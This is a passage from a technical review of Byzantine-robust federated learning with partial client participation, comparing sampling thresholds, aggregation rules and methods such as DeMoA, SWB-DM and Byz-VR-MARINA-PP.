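| Faulty share of the population | Sample that keeps an honest majority | Sample for an error floor of the best order |
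|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 3,872 |
| 10% | 28 | 389 |
| 20% | 60 | 196 |
| 30% | 150 | 325 |
| 40% | 634 | 1,292 |

The first size grows only with the logarithm of T. If 20% of clients are faulty, a million rounds would require 91 clients instead of 60. If 0.1% are faulty, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible for attacks that tamper with phones' data, seven clients are enough. Faulty majorities are therefore mainly a danger for small samples from populations with many faulty clients.

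In the example with 100 clients, 20 of them faulty, the formulas give a sample size of 60 for an honest majority and 100 for the best error floor. The 60 is higher than necessary because the formula ignores population size. With only 20 faulty clients, a sample of 41 can never have a faulty majority, and the exact hypergeometric calculation shows that 27 clients are enough to meet the 99% target.

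But an honest majority alone doesn't give a good guarantee. With 27 clients, the server has to set f to 13, so κ is at least f/(n − 2f) = 13. With 60 clients, it can set f to 20, which reduces this lower bound to 1. With all 100 clients, the bound is 0.33.

These calculations use the number of faulty clients, not their identities, so they also apply if a different 20 clients are faulty in each round, provided that the faulty set doesn't depend on the sample. An adversary that learns the sample before choosing which 20 clients to corrupt can corrupt every client in a sample of ten or 20. Random sampling gives no protection against this adversary, so the server must sample at least 41 clients to guarantee an honest majority.

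Allouah and colleagues tested the threshold on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, with 150 clients, 30 of them faulty, over 500 rounds. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients, while the formula gives a minimum of 57. As in the example, the formula seems to overestimate how many clients the server needs to sample.

In their convergence theorem, the error floor still includes gradient noise and is of order κ(σ²/K + G²) when each client takes K local steps. Worker momentum could remove the noise, but a client that the server rarely picks has few recent gradients to average. Taking more local steps can reduce the noise instead, because each update then averages over more examples. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, raising K from 5 to 35 made the model more accurate under the stronger attacks.

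### Violated conditions and actual failures

*Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) uses the term "dynamic participation exposure" for rounds in which the sample violates, or comes close to violating, the conditions of the aggregation rule. Maric and Abbas stress that such a round doesn't have to damage the model. Suppose six of ten clients are faulty, but three of them send 1,000 and the other three send −1,000. The four honest values are then in the middle of the sorted list, and the median falls among them. A faulty majority has to push in the same direction to control the result, which is likely in a coordinated attack but less so when machines fail independently.

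The paper is mainly analysis and recommendations, but it includes some simulations in which 30 of 200 clients are faulty and each client takes part in a round with a fixed probability. When that probability is 2%, about four clients take part on average, and in 21% of rounds at least 33% of the participants are faulty. The paper counts these rounds as exposed, but their share depends heavily on the threshold. A round with one faulty client among three counts as exposed, although the median of three values can tolerate one faulty value. With a threshold of one half, only about 10% of rounds are exposed.

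Maric and Abbas also simulated training with the median while faulty clients flipped the signs of their updates. After 300 rounds, the squared error was below 0.001 when 30% of clients took part and about 0.01 when 3% did. They attribute the difference to exposure. Some of it may come from having fewer honest updates to combine, but they report no run at 3% without faulty clients to test this.

They recommend that servers wait for a minimum number of replies. In the simulation with 3% participation, they set this minimum to eight. Discarding every smaller round removed the spikes in the error but slowed training, because about three quarters of rounds have fewer than eight replies. Saving the replies until eight had arrived avoided most of the delay. Bad rounds can still occur, since with 15% of clients faulty, about 2% of groups of eight have at least four faulty members.

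In *SWB-DM*, Saranraj, Saranya and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and set f for Krum and Bulyan from the faulty share of the population. With four faulty clients and samples of 11, Bulyan reached about 52% accuracy under both adaptive attacks they tested. They describe Bulyan's condition, n ≥ 4f + 3, as just satisfied because they set f to 2. But a random sample of 11 contains more than two of the four faulty clients in 37% of rounds, so the condition was often violated without causing training to fail.

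With six faulty clients, Bulyan's accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing. Saranraj and colleagues see this as evidence of a sharp boundary at n = 4f + 3. Bulyan may instead have failed because f was set to 3, which leaves its second step with no values to average when n = 11.

Very small samples caused more obvious failures. With two clients per round, the median as implemented returned the smaller of the two values for each parameter. Under the inner-product manipulation attack, this was usually the attacker's value, and accuracy stayed at exactly 10% for 20 rounds. The usual definition of the median averages the two values, which would have given the plain mean. Krum cannot meet its condition with two clients, and in the seventh round it selected a faulty update that turned almost all of the model's 545,098 parameters into invalid numbers. A server can prevent this kind of failure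 by refusing to aggregate when the sample is too small for its rule.

### Clients that choose when to take part

So far, faulty and honest clients have been equally likely to take part. An attacker may be able to make its clients more available, for example by keeping them plugged in and connected. If faulty clients join a round with probability p_B and honest ones with probability p_H, Maric and Abbas give the expected faulty share among participants as

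f_pop · p_B / (f_pop · p_B + (N − f_pop) · p_H),

where f_pop is the number of faulty clients in the population. (Strictly, this is the ratio of the expected numbers.) With 20 faulty clients among 100, p_B = 0.3 and p_H = 0.1, a round has on average six faulty and eight honest participants. The faulty share rises from 20% to about 43%.

A faulty share of 43% is still below one half, but it leaves little margin for random variation. At least half of the participants are faulty in 33% of rounds, compared with 2.8% when every client joins with probability 0.1. Larger samples also help much less. In a very large population with this faulty share, the formula for an honest majority requires about 1,250 clients per round instead of 60.

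If the attacker's clients always took part, they would make up about 71% of participants. A server that picks clients itself is safer than one that accepts every volunteer, but faulty clients will still be overrepresented if they always answer and honest ones often don't. Preventing honest clients from answering has the same effect.

An attacker could also hold its clients back for rounds with few honest participants. Maric and Abbas suggest limiting the weight of clients that take part unusually often and, in satellite networks, using the known orbits to predict when few clients will be available. They didn't simulate attackers that choose their rounds, so there is no evidence of how well these measures work. A limit on frequent participants could also penalise honest clients with good connections, and an attacker could stay just below it.

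### Limiting the damage of a faulty majority

A server can limit the damage from faulty majorities instead of trying to prevent them. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2024) proved in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* that training can survive rounds in which every sampled client is faulty. Their method, Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, builds on a variance-reduction approach in which clients usually report only changes in their gradients.

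The server keeps a running estimate of the gradient. In an ordinary round, the model moves from x to x′ and a small random sample of clients reports changes in their gradients between the two points. The server shortens any report longer than

λ = α · ‖x′ − x‖

to length λ, aggregates the reports with a robust rule and adds the result to its estimate. If the loss on every example has smoothness L, an honest client's gradient cannot change by more than L · ‖x′ − x‖. With α = L and no compression of messages, clipping therefore leaves honest reports unchanged.

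Suppose L = 1 and the model moves by 0.1. If all ten sampled clients are faulty and report a change of 1,000, the server clips each report to 0.1. The true change is between −0.1 and 0.1, so the median of the clipped reports is off by at most 0.2. This maximum error shrinks as training converges and the steps get shorter.

Errors can still add up over several rounds, so a larger group of clients occasionally sends complete gradients, which the server aggregates into a new estimate. Because the server doesn't clip these gradients, the group must be large enough that faulty clients can't be a majority, which in the example means at least 41 clients.

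Allouah and colleagues object that the error bound is inversely proportional to how often these larger rounds happen. If each client has 1,000 examples and the method is to use about as much computation as ordinary stochastic training, a larger round can happen only about once in 1,000 rounds, so the error bound is of order 1,000G². Their objection concerns an earlier version of the paper by Malinovsky and colleagues, who have since added a simplified method with a better bound.

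### Keeping the last update of absent clients

Another solution, from *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2026), is for the server to store one vector for each client and apply the robust rule to all N stored vectors in every round, including those of absent clients. If 20 of 100 clients are always faulty, at most 20 of the stored vectors are bad, even in a round where all the sampled clients are faulty. The method, now named DeMoA, was called D-Byz-SGDM in an earlier version of the paper from 2025.

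Each stored vector is a momentum. If the server samples each client with probability p, client i's momentum becomes

mᵢ,ₜ = (1 − αp) · mᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + α · gᵢ,ₜ if the client takes part, and

mᵢ,ₜ = (1 − αp) · mᵢ,ₜ₋₁ if it does not.

With α = 0.5 and p = 0.1, every stored momentum shrinks by 5% per round, and a client that takes part adds half of its new gradient. Averaged over the random sampling, the new gradient has a weight of 5% per round, as in ordinary momentum. A simpler design would halve a client's momentum when it takes part and leave it unchanged otherwise. This has the same average but a larger variance, because the amount of shrinking depends on whether the client is sampled.

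When all clients draw from the same data, the error vanishes as training goes on. Otherwise an error floor of order (f/n) · G² remains, where f/n is the share of faulty clients in the whole population. Sampling fewer clients slows convergence but doesn't raise the order of this floor.

The theorem also limits the share of faulty clients. With a typical rule (c = 10 in the paper's definition), identical data across clients, α = 1 and p = 0.1, fewer than about 0.19% of clients may be faulty. Otsuka and colleagues call this condition mild because it doesn't become stricter as participation falls towards zero, but it allows only one faulty client in about 540. A smaller α relaxes the condition, but tolerating a faulty share of 20% would require α below about 0.009, which means a very long memory.

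In the main experiments, five of 25 clients were faulty. On CIFAR-10, each client took part in a round with probability 10%, so faulty clients outnumbered honest ones in about 7% of rounds. Federated averaging with a robust aggregation rule, with or without momentum, collapsed in the first pass through the data. DeMoA kept training and had the best final accuracy in most settings across five attacks. A version of Byz-VR-MARINA-PP with momentum, which has no convergence guarantee, was also mostly stable but less accurate, and sometimes failed when clients had differently distributed data.

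These results used centred clipping as the aggregation rule, and DeMoA did poorly with some other rules. Otsuka and colleagues also tested 50% participation on MNIST, where the other methods collapsed by the fourth of ten passes. In that setting, a faulty majority should occur only about once in 2,200 rounds, and the whole run lasted 300 rounds, so either the run was unlucky or something else contributed to the collapse.

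SWB-DM, the method of Saranraj and colleagues, stores each client's last trained model instead of its momentum. Its aggregation rule, SWB, divides the models into blocks, rotates each block at random, sorts the values within it and takes a trimmed mean across clients at each position in the sorted lists. It then puts the values back in the order they have in the client whose sorted block is closest to the result, a step that is not supported by a proof.

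The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ten rounds with six of 20 clients faulty, averaged over several attacks and two random seeds.

| Method | Ten clients per round | Two clients per round |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 38.9% | 39.7% |
| Median | 32.9% | 21.1% |
| SWB without stored models | 31.7% | 40.6% |
| SWB-DM | 35.9% | 14.5% |
| FLTrust | 54.4% | 47.7% |

Storing models helped slightly when ten clients took part in each round, but made the result much worse when only two did, because most of the stored models were old. After ten rounds with two clients each, about a third of clients have never taken part.

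Between rounds 10 and 25, SWB-DM gained 13 percentage points on average over all settings, compared with 2 to 8 for the other methods. With two clients per round, its average gain was 15 points, which would bring the 14.5% in the table to about 30%, still below what plain averaging had reached after ten rounds. SWB-DM ended at chance level in two of 64 settings, fewer than most methods. SWB alone did so in five, the median in ten and FLTrust in none.

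In a test with 500 honest clients, 50 per round, SWB-DM reached 17% accuracy after 40 rounds. The median with stored models reached 21%, and plain averaging reached 30% after only ten rounds. Storing whole models to get an honest majority therefore seems to slow learning considerably. DeMoA's stored momentums may do less harm as they get older, since they lose influence over time, but the experiments are too different to compare the two methods directly.

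### When the stored clients change sides

Both methods assume that the same clients are faulty throughout. Saranraj and colleagues state this explicitly, and Otsuka and colleagues define their goal as the average loss of one fixed honest group. Otsuka and colleagues say their guarantee covers adaptive attacks, but it only allows faulty clients to adapt what they send, not the set of faulty clients to change.

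How much this assumption matters depends on what the server stores. If each client's new report replaces its old one, a stored report is bad whenever the client was faulty the last time it took part. A client that recovers still has a bad report on the server until it is next sampled, while a client that has just become faulty still has a good one. If 20 of 100 clients are faulty at any time and the changes are independent of the sampling, these effects cancel, and on average 20 stored reports are bad.

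The cancellation fails if clients are more likely to take part while they are faulty. The table uses the earlier participation probabilities of 0.3 for faulty clients and 0.1 for honest ones.

| What the server aggregates | Average faulty share, same 20 clients faulty throughout | Average faulty share, new random 20 every round |
|---|---|---|
| Current reports, equal participation | 20% | 20% |
| Current reports, faulty clients join more often | 43% | 43% |
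| Last report of every client, equal participation | 20% | 20% |
| Last report of every client, faulty clients join more often | 20% | 43% |

If the same clients stay faulty, storing each client's latest report removes the attacker's advantage, because each client has one stored report however often it takes part. If the faulty clients change every round, the advantage returns, because a client is more likely to have sent its last report while it was faulty. Storing reports still makes the share of bad reports vary less. At least half of the 100 stored reports are bad about 9% of the time, compared with 33% of rounds when the server uses only current reports.

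An adversary that corrupts clients after the server has picked them does more damage. If it takes over all ten sampled clients in every round and releases them afterwards, more than half of the 100 stored reports are bad after seven rounds, even though only ten clients are faulty at once. If the attack then stops, bad reports remain the majority until enough of those clients have taken part again.

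Momentum makes changing identities more harmful because a new report only partly replaces the old one. With α = 0.1 and p = 0.1, DeMoA's memory lasts about 100 rounds, in which a client takes part about ten times. If a random 20% of clients are faulty in each round, a client has an 89% chance of sending at least one faulty report in ten. Large errors would then affect most of the stored momentums. A client with a clean copy of its momentum can repair the stored one the next time it takes part. Otherwise the error fades gradually, as with worker momentum. Sampling prolongs the damage because clients add new gradients less often.

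By contrast, Byz-VR-MARINA-PP stores one estimate for the whole system and nothing about individual clients. A recovered client therefore counts as honest immediately, although the proof still assumes a fixed honest group.

No one seems to have tested DeMoA or SWB-DM with a faulty set that changes during training. Neither paper tested attacks aimed at the stored updates, though both list this as future work. A simple test would redraw the faulty clients every K rounds, as Dorfman and colleagues did for DynaBRO, and vary K and the participation rate separately.

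Storing updates is also practical only for fairly small populations. At four bytes per parameter, an update for a model with ten million parameters takes up 40 megabytes, so storing one for each of a million clients would take 40 terabytes. If the server sampled 50 of these clients per round, each would take part about once in 20,000 rounds, and most stored updates would be too old to be useful. Sampling a few hundred clients per round is easier for such a server, and it makes a faulty majority in the sample very unlikely unless the faulty share of the population is close to one half.
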